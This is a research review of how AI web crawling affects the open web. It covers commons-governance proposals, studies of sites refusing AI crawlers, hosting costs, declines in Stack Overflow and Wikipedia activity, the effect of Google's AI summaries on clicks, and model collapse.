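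The last check is whether the model the public uses is the one the trust inspected. A cloud company that hosts the model could compare the digital fingerprints of the two. If a developer runs the model on its own machines and keeps its internal numbers private, Chan and colleagues concede that the trust can do little. The check is therefore weakest for the largest technology companies, where it matters most, because they own their data centres.

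Developers would also need a reason to agree. Governments could make the trust's approval a condition of selling a model, or the trust could award a label like Fair Trade's. The law could also let the trust license pages that carry no licence, which developers otherwise use at some legal risk. Chan and colleagues note that the trust would lose bargaining power if models could learn as well from AI-generated text as from human writing, so they suggest setting it up early.

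### Ostrom's principles on the open web

Some of the self-governing communities Ostrom studied had lasted for centuries, and in 1990 she listed eight features that such arrangements tended to have. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies the list to AI. The table compares the open web with each feature.

| Principle | On the open web |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Weak. Anyone can run a crawler, and many hide who they are |
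| Rules that fit local conditions, with users contributing to upkeep | Partly met. Each site can set its own limits, but crawlers contribute nothing |
| People affected can help change the rules | Weak. Standards bodies are open to all, but few site owners take part |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Partly met. Logs record requests, but not what becomes of the text |
| Penalties that start small and grow | Weak. A site can slow a crawler, then block it, but only if it recognises it |
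| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | Weak. The usual forum is a court |
| Governments respect users' right to organise | Uncertain, because of competition law |
| Small groups nested within larger ones | Partly met. Sites, platforms and standards bodies exist but seldom act together |

Unidentified crawlers cause several of these failures, because nobody can exclude, monitor or penalise an operator they can't identify. Better identification would make all three easier, but it would also bring the gatekeeping that EFF fears.

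A deeper problem is that developers have less to lose from depletion than the fishers in Ostrom's cases, who lived off the stock they were protecting and so benefited from their own restraint. Millions of other people write the pages that developers take, and a developer with a large archive can manage for some time without new ones. Garrido-Merchán adds that free-riding is worse with information than with fish, since copying costs nothing while upkeep stays expensive. He finds penalties the least developed of the eight features in AI projects, although he based his ratings on his own judgement, not measurement.

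The principles fit better where a group can decide who belongs. Garrido-Merchán's example is Common Voice, a collection of speech recordings that volunteers make for AI training. He contrasts it with LAION-5B, a huge set of scraped images and captions, open to all but with no comparable way to settle questions of consent. Wikipedia's editors are also a community in Ostrom's sense and could agree on terms for their own site. There are few enough large developers that they could make rules among themselves if they had a reason to.

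Vincent argues for "data rules", meaning widely accepted and enforced norms about who may use which data for training, retrieval and testing. He says AI companies could benefit from such rules because they sell text that competitors can copy to train cheaper models. In his invented example, a laboratory stands to lose $5 billion in contracts to such a competitor. Rules protecting everybody's text would prevent that loss but cost the laboratory $2 billion in back payments and $1 billion for new data, leaving it $2 billion better off. However, a laboratory might be able to protect its own output through contracts or a narrower law, without paying authors.

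Vincent wants groups of creators to bargain using standard contracts, but he worries that strict rules would turn shared knowledge into merchandise. He wants it to stay easy for communities to publish openly, and might define some kinds of content as "commons by default", free for certain organisations to train on. Part of the web would then have the boundaries it now lacks, but someone with authority would have to set them.

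### Old copies, competition law and control of the money

Any limit on new collection would come after the leading developers have copied most of what they wanted. A cap on requests would add to their advantage, because newcomers would have to build their collections under a limit the leaders never faced. A shared crawl with an archive narrows the gap. Common Crawl holds over 300 billion pages, so a newcomer can start with much of the old web. A levy on revenue addresses the leaders' advantage most directly, because a company pays on what it sells now, regardless of when it copied the text. Under the trust, an established developer would have to train each new model from scratch on licensed data, if the checks worked.

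Competition law is a problem for any scheme that developers run themselves. An agreement among rivals to crawl each site less would be hard to object to. But if they also agreed on what to pay for text, they would become the single buyer that holds down prices in the model of Dai and colleagues. The United States gave fishing cooperatives an antitrust exemption in 1934 so that their members could catch and market fish together. Developers would probably need something similar for a joint crawl that excluded outsiders. A crawl open to everyone on equal terms carries less risk. A government could avoid this problem by setting up the scheme in law, as the levy and the trust both require.

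That gives politicians influence over money that newspapers and broadcasters may come to depend on. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might press the trust to hand over data for an intelligence agency's model, or to drop facts it disliked from the collection. They would make the trustees independent, as central bankers are, and fund the trust from royalties so that it did not have to ask for a budget. To limit the companies' influence, they suggest disclosure of funding, strict conflict-of-interest rules and outside oversight. Royalties also create a conflict of interest, because a newsroom that depends on a share of AI revenue has a stake in the industry it reports on. A fixed formula for dividing the money would limit favouritism better than yearly grants, but it would be slower to adjust when people started writing to earn more under it.

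## Whether scraping makes websites close

A cap on requests or a shared crawl would keep pages open only if crawling leads owners to close them. In the stock model, this effect is g, the extra fraction of open pages that owners close each year per unit of crawling. Since 2024, researchers have counted how many sites turn AI crawlers away, but finding out why the sites do so is harder.

### The 2024 audit

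In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three large public collections of training text that all come from Common Crawl. They took the 2,000 sites that supply the most text to each collection (3,950 after removing duplicates) and added 10,000 more at random from those that appear in all three. They then used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, to track each site's robots.txt file monthly from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's text as restricted if the file barred at least one of seven organisations from the whole site: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

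Between April 2023 and April 2024, robots.txt files came to restrict over 25 percent of the tokens from the largest sites and over 5 percent of those in the three collections as a whole. News sites changed the most, going from refusing at least one crawler for 3 percent of their text in the large-site sample to nearly 45 percent.

The headline figures count a site as restricted even if it refuses only one developer. Most developers were refused access to much less than a quarter of the text on C4's largest sites. Owners refused OpenAI access to 25.9 percent of it, Anthropic and Common Crawl to 13.3 percent each, Google's AI crawler to 9.8 percent and Meta to 4.1 percent.

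The steep rise in refusals also exaggerates how much owners' views changed. It came just after OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler would obey robots.txt. Some owners had probably objected to scraping earlier but had no crawler name to list in the file.

### Newer counts

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, followed news sites for another year. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses the accuracy of news outlets, to pick 3,369 reputable sites and 710 that spread misinformation. Then they checked the sites' robots.txt files for the names of 63 AI crawlers. The share of reputable sites refusing at least one of these crawlers rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to 50 percent in January 2024, then more slowly to nearly 60 percent in May 2025. The table shows the share of reputable sites that refused each of three crawlers.

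| Crawler | Sept 2023 | Jan 2024 | May 2024 | Jan 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPTBot | 16% | 45% | 53% | 52% | 53% |
| Common Crawl's CCBot | 5% | 33% | 41% | 48% | 48% |
| Anthropic's ClaudeBot | under 1% | under 2% | 7% | 38% | 42% |

Refusals of GPTBot stopped rising after about nine months. Much of the later growth in refusals came from website owners adding more crawlers to block lists they already had.

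Common Crawl had been crawling the web since 2008, yet only one in twenty reputable news sites refused it in September 2023. Four months later, a third did. Owners had probably learned what AI developers were doing with its archive, since the crawler's name was not newly published and a sudden increase in its traffic seems unlikely. If so, they were objecting to how people used the text, and fewer visits from crawlers would not have changed their minds.

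*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers far more of the web, using robots.txt files fetched from the million most visited websites in September 2025. Of those sites, 10.6 percent refused GPTBot and 9.5 percent refused Common Crawl. The share refusing GPTBot was about a quarter among the thousand most popular sites and 4 percent among shopping sites. Only 4 percent of sites refused Google's search crawler, and that share stayed steady from 2023 to 2025, so owners had not turned against all crawlers. But they depend on Google for readers and may have let its crawler in despite similar objections.

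Refusals of AI crawlers may now be growing more slowly. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes an earlier study of popular sites, which found that refusals surged and then grew more slowly, while a small but rising number of sites explicitly invited AI crawlers.

These counts don't measure what happens when a crawler requests a page. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, tested this in October 2026 with a program that requested the same pages several times within a minute or two, changing only the name it gave. They got usable results from 4,705 of the most popular sites, and counted a refusal only if the site served the page to an ordinary Chrome browser.

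| Name the program gave | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Firefox, an ordinary browser | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT | 21.2% |
| Googlebot, Google's search crawler | 21.6% |
| CCBot | 25.3% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% |

Few popular sites would block the real Googlebot, but many check whether a visitor using that name comes from Google's network, and Chen and colleagues ran their program from a university. They suspected that sites were also treating their imitation AI crawlers as impostors, so they asked Anthropic's real fetcher to retrieve 180 pages that had blocked their imitation of it. The real fetcher retrieved 77 percent of the pages and declined another 14 percent because of robots.txt or another opt-out, while sites blocked it from only 2 percent.

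About 17.7 percent of sites had refused the imitation of Anthropic's fetcher. If those 180 pages were typical, the real fetcher would fail to get pages from about 4 percent of sites. However, Chen and colleagues tested only a fetcher that gets pages for users, and sites may refuse training crawlers more often.

In a sample of less popular sites, 20 to 22 percent refused the training crawlers, but only 8 to 11 percent refused programs that fetch pages for users. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to a default rule at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages for about half of those sites. An owner who has never thought about AI may therefore be refusing crawlers because of Cloudflare's default. Lacsina reports in *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today* that Cloudflare introduced new rules for AI bots in September 2026.

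The stock model assumes that steady crawling closes the same fraction of the remaining open pages every year. In the counts, news sites' refusals of GPTBot look more like a one-time reaction by the owners who objected. If the tenth of popular sites that refuse GPTBot were the only ones that would ever close, the open stock, using the invented numbers, would fall from 1,000 million pages to about 900 million and stay there. Steady closure at the invented rate, with publishing unaffected, would reduce it to 500 million. However, news sites' move in 2026 towards refusing every crawler they have not approved could bring another round of closures.

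### Why a refusal is not the same as closure

Fox (2026) reports in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* that robots.txt works for training and search crawlers, but most programs that fetch a page for a user ignore it. A site has to block those programs at its server, and many don't. Chen and colleagues found that 62 percent of the sites whose robots.txt disallowed such a program served it the page anyway.

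Developers also keep what they collected before the refusal. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages filtered from Common Crawl, more than a fifth of the text gathered before 2024 came from pages that were off limits to Common Crawl by August 2025 because their sites refused it access. Developers can also get new text from sites that refuse their training crawlers. If a site refuses GPTBot but admits ChatGPT-User, its text may appear in people's conversations with ChatGPT, and a company that trains on conversations would then be training on the site's text.

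Some refusals are mistakes. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5 percent of sites refused two crawler names that Anthropic said it did not use, but did not refuse ClaudeBot, the name it did use.

Counting robots.txt files can also understate how much of the web is closed. In Chen and colleagues' test, 88 percent of the refusals met by programs that fetch pages for users came from sites whose robots.txt allowed them. Terms of service can also forbid crawling. Longpre and colleagues estimated that such terms covered 45 percent of C4's text in 2024, although most crawlers ignore them.

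There is much less evidence on logins and paywalls, which also keep out human readers. Longpre and colleagues had people check sites for paywalls in 2024 and found them on 24.6 percent of the largest sites in their sample but only 1.6 percent of the random ones. A single count can't show whether paywalls are spreading. Newspapers were adding them long before ChatGPT because they were losing advertising income. Linking a new paywall to scraping would require knowing when similar sites added theirs and how much scraping each had experienced. Longpre and colleagues forecast that more sites will use logins and paywalls to avoid training.

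### What crawlers cost a host

Scrapers can cost far more to serve than their share of visits suggests. According to *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, they generate 65 percent of the most expensive traffic at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, and left it struggling to serve human readers when traffic spiked.

*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) cites a further Wikimedia figure, that AI bots account for only about 35 percent of page views. Bots therefore generate about three and a half times as many expensive requests per page viewed as everyone else does. The difference comes from caching. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in regional centres near its readers, where serving them takes few resources. Crawlers more often request pages that few people read, which have to come from the main data centres. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* also describes an experiment that added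 AI traffic to a caching server. The number of requests for pages not in the cache doubled when AI made up a quarter of the traffic and tripled when it made up all of it.

Chatbots also add to the load on websites through grounding, which means fetching web pages to help answer a user's question. One question to ChatGPT or Claude can trigger 10 to 40 fetches, according to another study that *Fetch, Read, Reuse* cites, and the systems reuse a fetched page for only about 10 to 15 minutes.

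Small hosts can struggle with much less traffic. The Community Science Institute, which publishes water quality data for New York State, received over 150,000 page hits in 20 days, and *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) estimates that bots made 80 to 95 percent of them. That averages only one hit every 12 seconds, but it slowed the site for human users. The evidence against AI crawlers is partly circumstantial. The visits came from all over the world to a site about one region's water, and at regular intervals that didn't look like people browsing.

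Wikipedia has stayed open, while the institute turned to blocking. The audits provide little evidence about hosts like the institute, because they mostly sample popular sites or sites that supply a lot of text. If server load is closing small archives and libraries, as Invest in Open Infrastructure fears, the audits would largely miss it.

### Server costs, lost visits or a licence fee

Owners may refuse crawlers because serving them is expensive, because AI answers take away their readers, or because they want developers to pay for a licence. A shared crawl would satisfy only the owners worried about server costs. The pattern of refusals is some evidence of which motive matters most.

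An owner worried about server costs would turn away any heavy visitor, whatever it did with the pages. The Community Science Institute, for example, gives its data away and blocks bots to keep its site usable, not to protect the data. In Chen and colleagues' test, retail, travel, finance and government sites refused every automated visitor, which suggests a general defence against bots. News sites refused training crawlers more often (28 percent of the time) than the imitation Googlebot (18 percent).

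Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' comparison of reputable and misinformation sites suggests the same thing. Both kinds of site pay for servers, and their servers refused a program calling itself ClaudeBot at similar rates, 25 and 26 percent, though the reputable sites blocked an older Anthropic name more often, at 18 percent compared with 10. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60 percent of the reputable ones used it to refuse at least one AI crawler, compared with 9 percent of the misinformation ones. Server costs could explain the similar rates of blocking ClaudeBot, but not such a large gap in robots.txt.

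Website owners refuse training crawlers more often than they refuse the programs that fetch pages to answer people's questions. If lost visits were their main motive, we would expect the opposite. Of the million sites in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study, 10.6 percent refused GPTBot, a training crawler, and 6.5 percent refused ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for users. In Chen and colleagues' test, 350 sites refused only training crawlers, and 16 refused only the programs that fetch pages for users.

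Zhao and Berman tested the motive more directly by checking whether a publisher was more likely to start refusing AI crawlers after a week when its visits fell. They found no such link in any of their three sources of traffic data. But the test covered a small group of large publishers, and almost all of its data predates Google's AI summaries. Publishers can also act on losses they only expect. And a publisher that fears losing readers may still admit the programs that fetch pages for users, since a link in an AI answer brings in more people than no mention.

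A site owner who wants a licence fee would refuse all AI crawlers and then admit those of companies that paid. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that several newspapers, including The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde, admitted OpenAI's crawlers but refused others, which they attribute to licensing deals. Some sites now request payment automatically, and in Chen and colleagues' test, 3.9 percent of the refusals of AI crawlers used a standard code meaning that the visitor has to pay. Zhao and Berman suggest that some publishers accept a loss of visits to strengthen their position in negotiations, but did not test this. The newspapers' behaviour doesn't prove it either, because a publisher that had refused crawlers on principle would also have to admit a company's crawlers after signing a contract with it.

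If publishers refuse AI crawlers in order to sell licences, those with no prospect of a deal should refuse less often. Zhao and Berman found that about 75 percent of the top publishers refused AI crawlers, compared with fewer than 60 percent of the 500 largest news sites and fewer than 10 percent of the top retailers. This pattern fits the licence motive, but it could also arise because large publishers have more staff to keep a robots.txt file up to date and retailers want AI systems to recommend their products.

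Sites also close out of distrust. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found 27 reputable news sites that had explicitly allowed an AI crawler some access and later refused it entirely. In 26 cases the crawler belonged to Perplexity, an AI search company, and the change came in July 2024, a month after news reports that Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt. This is the clearest sign that a developer's conduct led sites to close. But the group is small, and sites that changed their robots.txt files in the same month may share an owner or supplier.

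None of these researchers measured how much crawling each site received before it refused, so we can't estimate g from their counts. A better study would compare sites that crawlers visited heavily with similar sites they visited lightly, or follow hosts whose traffic suddenly dropped.

Zhao and Berman provide the best comparison of sites that refuse scrapers with sites that don't, measuring what happened after owners closed their sites. The 7 percent fall in visits was confined to the largest publishers. They found a clear loss among the top 50 but none among those ranked 101 to 500, and after about 20 weeks they could no longer distinguish the effect from chance. Some publishers dropped their refusals in 2024. Large publishers have had a reason to reopen their pages, although the stock model assumed that closed pages stay closed. Small publishers seem to lose little by staying closed.

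### Admitting only approved crawlers

*More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Reuters and Time had begun to block AI bots by default and admit only those on an approved list. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that the Journal has since begun to disallow bots by default too.

This reverses the way most sites have used robots.txt. When a file lists the crawlers that an owner refuses, a new crawler can come in until the owner hears of it. Reputable news sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers in their files in 2025, and still missed some. With an approved list, a new crawler stays out until the owner agrees to admit it. (A single opt-out instruction that AI companies promised to honour, described in CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026),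 would also save owners from naming every crawler.)

Lists of approved crawlers suit publishers that want to sell licences, because every developer has to ask for access. They also suit publishers worried about server load, and Deck describes the publishers as responding to bot traffic that now rivals their human readership. The lists favour companies that publishers already know. In Chen and colleagues' test, an unknown research bot could read about 94 percent of the sites, but none that admitted only approved crawlers.

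### Archives and researchers

Many owners who refuse AI developers also refuse the archives. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, 83 percent of sites that refused any of the other organisations also refused Common Crawl, and 32 percent also refused the Internet Archive. This is often deliberate, because developers can download Common Crawl's snapshots, so an owner who wants to keep new pages out of training has to refuse its crawler too. But researchers also use those snapshots, and more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl.

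*The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) reports that major publishers have begun to restrict the Wayback Machine, often because they fear that developers will train on its copies. News organisations are thereby making the archive less useful to journalists, who use it to recover deleted pages and check what a website said on an earlier date. Three News Corp sites in Zhao and Berman's study added entries for archival crawlers to their robots.txt files around the time they refused AI crawlers.

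Researchers also use the archives to study closure. Longpre et al. and Steinacker-Olsztyn et al. took their old robots.txt files from the Internet Archive, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took theirs from Common Crawl. If sites block the archives' crawlers, later researchers will find it harder to tell when other sites closed.

Researchers who crawl the web themselves encounter defences that sites did not necessarily build against AI. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, visited 10,000 popular sites with the kinds of automated browsers used in online privacy studies. Fifteen percent of sites blocked Chrome when it ran without a visible window, and 7 percent blocked the other set-ups. An earlier scan of 10,000 popular sites, also using Chrome without a window, found that 2.9 percent blocked it, but the two studies measured blocking differently. Many of these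 defences exist to stop attacks such as mass attempts to log in with stolen passwords, but their makers now also advertise them as protection against AI scrapers.

These blocks can distort research without anyone noticing. Gundelach and colleagues read 81 studies that used automated browsers and found that 83 percent did not mention blocking. One study they cite estimated that automated crawls miss up to 45 percent of the sites that track real visitors by their browsers' characteristics, largely because of bot detection and cookie-consent banners.

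A crawler can avoid many of these refusals by giving a false name. In Chen and colleagues' test, 61 percent of the refusals a program received under AI crawler names disappeared when it called itself Chrome. Blocking by name therefore mostly stops crawlers that identify themselves honestly. This gives operators a reason to hide their identity, which makes any quota on crawling harder to enforce.

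## Whether people publish less, and whether the text gets worse

A site can stay open to every crawler and still be depleted if people stop writing for it. In the stock model this effect is b, the fraction by which each unit of crawling cuts new publishing. It is easiest to see on Stack Overflow, because anyone can count the site's new questions in a public database. For Wikipedia and the news, researchers know a good deal about lost readers but much less about lost writing.

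### Stack Overflow from 2022 to 2026

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates how ChatGPT affected posting on Stack Overflow after OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. The paper compares Stack Overflow with four sites whose users had less use for ChatGPT. Two of them, the Russian version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, serve countries where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. The other two, Mathematics and MathOverflow, cover a subject that the free ChatGPT of the time handled badly. The comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all five sites, such as a holiday. After six months, weekly posts on Stack Overflow had fallen 25 percent relative to the other sites, and the average fall over the period was 15 percent. The paper treats 25 percent as a minimum because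 some people on the comparison sites were using ChatGPT too.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also looked at readers. From daily traffic data for the 1,000 most popular websites, they built a weighted mix of sites that had closely tracked Stack Overflow before ChatGPT, and used it to predict Stack Overflow's traffic without ChatGPT. By March 2023 Stack Overflow had about a million fewer visitors a day than predicted, a 12 percent drop. The number of questions also fell compared with the same months a year earlier. Reddit's programming forums, which cover many of the same topics, showed no decline. Burtch and colleagues think people stay on Reddit for social connection as well as answers.

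The two studies differ on who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the accounts asking questions were getting older on average, which suggests that newcomers left first. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell by similar amounts among first-time posters and people with more than 100 previous posts. They counted answers as well as questions, which may explain part of the difference. They also found that readers' votes on posts barely changed, so the site was losing good posts along with poor ones.

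Both studies end in the first half of 2023, and most of the decline came later. The yearly totals below come from PPC Land, a marketing news site that took them from Stack Overflow's database.

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,184,000 |
| 2020 | 1,855,000 |
| 2022 | 1,336,000 |
| 2023 | 789,000 |
| 2024 | 399,000 |
| 2025 | 109,000 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,000 |

People asked 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, compared with 109,120 in the month ChatGPT came out, according to Cornelißen (2026), *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*. Counts for single months vary by a few hundred depending on when somebody runs the query, so "about 1,000 a month" is safer than an exact figure. The database also leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the true fall is probably steeper.

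The site was already shrinking before ChatGPT. From 2016 to 2022, the yearly total of questions fell by about 141,000 a year. At that rate, people would be asking roughly 64,000 questions a month in 2026. AI is not necessarily responsible for the whole gap between 64,000 and 1,000. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49 percent of which were closed, got no response or were voted down without explanation. Users treated this way may have been quick to leave once they had somewhere else to ask. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' comparison also can't simply be extended to the present, because chatbots have become good at mathematics and the mathematics sites no longer show what a forum looks like without them.

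In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied which questions disappeared by having an AI model sort 54,600 Python programming questions, posted between 2020 and 2025, into three levels of difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to under 7 percent three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15 percent to 54 percent. Basic questions declined mainly on subjects that already had many old posts for a model to learn from.

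Gans argued that AI would take the easy questions and leave people answering harder ones. The share of hard questions has risen, as he expected, but their number has fallen. If the shares for Python questions held for the whole site, people asked about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and around 2,000 in December 2025. Gans would still count this as a gain if AI now answers the questions people no longer post well.

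Stack Overflow disputes claims that it is dying. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), it says critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". In its 2026 survey, 64 percent of developers said they visited less often for simple questions, while developers also reported asking more advanced ones and coming to check AI answers. This fairly describes how people use the archive of some 24 million questions, but it doesn't explain where new ones will come from. Cornelißen points out that a public answer used to help the next person with the same problem, and commenters noted when it had gone out of date, whereas a chatbot's answer stays in one person's chat history. The company running the chatbot may keep a copy, which is the quasi-enclosure that Vincent and Pham describe.

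### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia has also lost readers, but far fewer. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation estimated that human page views had fallen by roughly 8 percent in a year, and it attributed the drop to generative AI and AI summaries in search results, according to Pew Research Center. The estimate depends on separating people from bots, and bots viewed Wikipedia's pages more than 88 billion times in 2025. According to *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), a personal essay by a former chair of the foundation's board, page views have fallen 9 percent since 2016 while the internet has grown by 83 percent, so Wikipedia was losing ground for years before chatbots became common.

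*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates the effect of Google's summaries by comparing English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages, which the summaries had presumably not reached. If the effect it found lasted a year, search engines would send Wikipedia about 1.2 billion fewer visits. The comparison can't rule out that something else changed for English readers at the same time.

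*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) covered twelve language editions of Wikipedia. It found that visits grew more slowly where people could use ChatGPT, but it found little sign of any effect on edits or editor numbers. It attributes this to editing being a more social activity than looking something up. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared articles that resemble what ChatGPT would write on the subject with articles that do not. The similar articles lost views and may also have lost edits, especially if they were new, but the result for edits was inconclusive.

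Neither study rules out a slow loss. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports the foundation's worry that fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers and donors later. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fifth of editors quit every year and are normally replaced by readers who start editing. If readership drops by 8 percent and stays there, recruitment drops by 8 percent too. Wikipedia would then have 1.6 percent fewer editors after one year and 3.9 percent fewer after three, with the loss eventually approaching 8 percent. A study of the first year or so after ChatGPT's release would probably miss such a small change.

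### An experiment with Google's summaries

The best evidence on lost visits comes from *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places on its results page, usually above the links. Agarwal and Sen had 1,065 desktop Google users in the United States install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. For 396 people, Google worked as usual. For 374, the extension removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

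When Google had a summary to show, people who saw it clicked through to other websites 0.38 times per search on average, compared with 0.61 times for people whose summary the extension had deleted. The summary therefore reduced clicks to other websites by about 38 percent. With the summary, 72 percent of searches ended without any such click, compared with 54 percent without it. When Google had no summary to show, the two groups clicked equally often, as we would expect if the summary caused the difference.

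People did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more, and they rated their searches no better when they had the summaries. Over 95 percent in both groups either noticed no change to the page or weren't sure. In a revised version, which Agarwal and Sen describe for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, the loss of clicks is 39.8 percent. There, people who clicked through stayed on the sites no longer than people who had seen no summary, which does not support Google's claim that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. Only about 8 percent of all clicks were on links inside the summaries.

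The loss across all searches is smaller, because summaries appeared on only about 42 percent of them. If we assume for illustration that searches without a summary lead to 0.61 clicks each, Google's summaries reduce the total clicks it sends to websites by about 16 percent. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a trade survey that suggests a roughly similar loss, in which premium publishers reported a median fall of 10 percent in visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. The 16 percent would grow if Google put summaries on more searches.

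AI Mode may take more traffic from websites. Participants who kept using it clicked through far less than those using ordinary Google, but many others uninstalled the extension or got around it, so those who stayed were probably unusually fond of AI answers. The experiment was also limited to people using Chrome on a desktop. Agarwal and Sen had planned for about 1,500 participants, so they could have missed small changes in clicks on adverts.

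### From lost visits to lost articles

None of this measures what websites went on to publish. For news, the evidence is mostly about jobs. Business Insider's visits from search fell 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21 percent of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024, two years into that period, so the summaries can't account for the whole fall. Bauer Media announced in April 2026 that it would close its German digital subsidiary, cutting 160 jobs. One of its three stated reasons was that the summaries had reduced clicks. Some small sites have closed. PPC Land counts the closure of Overfishing.org, a non-commercial reference site that ran for 21 years, among the harms of AI Overviews.

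Closures like these are a poor guide to how much is published overall, because nobody counts the sites that opened in the same period or those that kept publishing after losing readers. In their study of publishers' refusals of crawlers, Zhao and Berman also found that large publishers had not increased the amount of text they published but had added more interactive and visual material, which AI answers replace less easily. Editorial work made up a growing share of these publishers' job adverts. The industry does not seem to be giving up on writing, although the editorial share of adverts can rise while the number of jobs falls.

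A news site can also respond to lost visits by publishing more, if it needs more pages to earn the same advertising income. The extra pages might be worse, and counting articles would then miss the harm. A useful study would have to count original reporting separately from rewritten press releases.

### Whether the harm comes from the answers or the copying

Limits on crawling can protect writing only if the copying does the damage, and in Agarwal and Sen's experiment it didn't. Google had crawled the same pages for everyone, and the groups differed only in whether the summary appeared on the screen, so the summary caused the whole 38 percent loss of clicks. Letting publishers opt out of the summaries, as Britain's competition authority has proposed, may not bring the clicks back, because Google can summarise other sites instead.

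Stack Overflow was even easier to copy. The site releases its posts under a free licence, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues downloaded theirs in bulk from the Internet Archive, so a developer could get them all without a crawler. It is unclear whether ChatGPT would have drawn programmers away if it had never learned from those posts. All three studies found that questions fell most in the popular languages and topics, which have the most material to learn from. But that material includes manuals, tutorials and free code, and a model could have learned a lot of programming from those alone. If so, questions would have fallen anyway, perhaps a little later.

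So b seems to come mainly from answering questions, and a limit on new copying would help most in subjects such as news, where old copies soon go out of date.

### What happens when models learn from models

Model collapse, in which contamination makes later models worse, starts with a sampling error that each generation passes on to the next.

Suppose one page in a hundred is about some rare subject. A first model trains on 100 pages and reproduces their mix of subjects. It writes 100 new pages, a second model trains only on those, and so on. The chance that a batch of 100 pages contains nothing on the rare subject is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. If that happens, the subject is lost permanently, because later models have no pages about it to train on. If the batch contains two or three such pages, the next model writes about the subject slightly too often, but the batch it writes could still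 contain none. The chance that the subject has vanished is 53 percent after two batches and more than 80 percent after ten.

Bigger batches slow this a great deal. If each batch has 10,000 pages, about 100 of them on the rare subject, that subject would almost certainly survive ten generations. Rarer material goes first, so subjects a hundred times rarer would still disappear.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed the same decline in a real language model. They trained Meta's small OPT-125m model further on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. When they gave the models a passage about medieval church architecture to continue, the early generations produced something recognisable, but the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails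 of different colours. In another run, they kept a tenth of the original human text in every round, and the models got only slightly worse.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) argued that developers don't discard old web data each time they train a new model, and tested what happens when they add machine-written text to the human text instead of replacing it. Small language models, image models and models of molecules all got steadily worse when machine-generated data replaced the earlier data, and stayed roughly stable when the data accumulated.

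The page example shows why. If the original 100 pages stay and each round adds 100 machine-written ones, the second batch is half of the collection, so its sampling error counts half as much. Statisticians usually add errors as squares, so the second batch adds a quarter of the original sample's squared error, and the third, which is a third of the collection, adds a ninth. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, never passes about 1.64 times the original squared error. If each batch replaced the previous one instead, each would add 1 and the total would grow without limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same bound for a simple statistical model. The rare page also can't disappear, since the human original is still in the collection.

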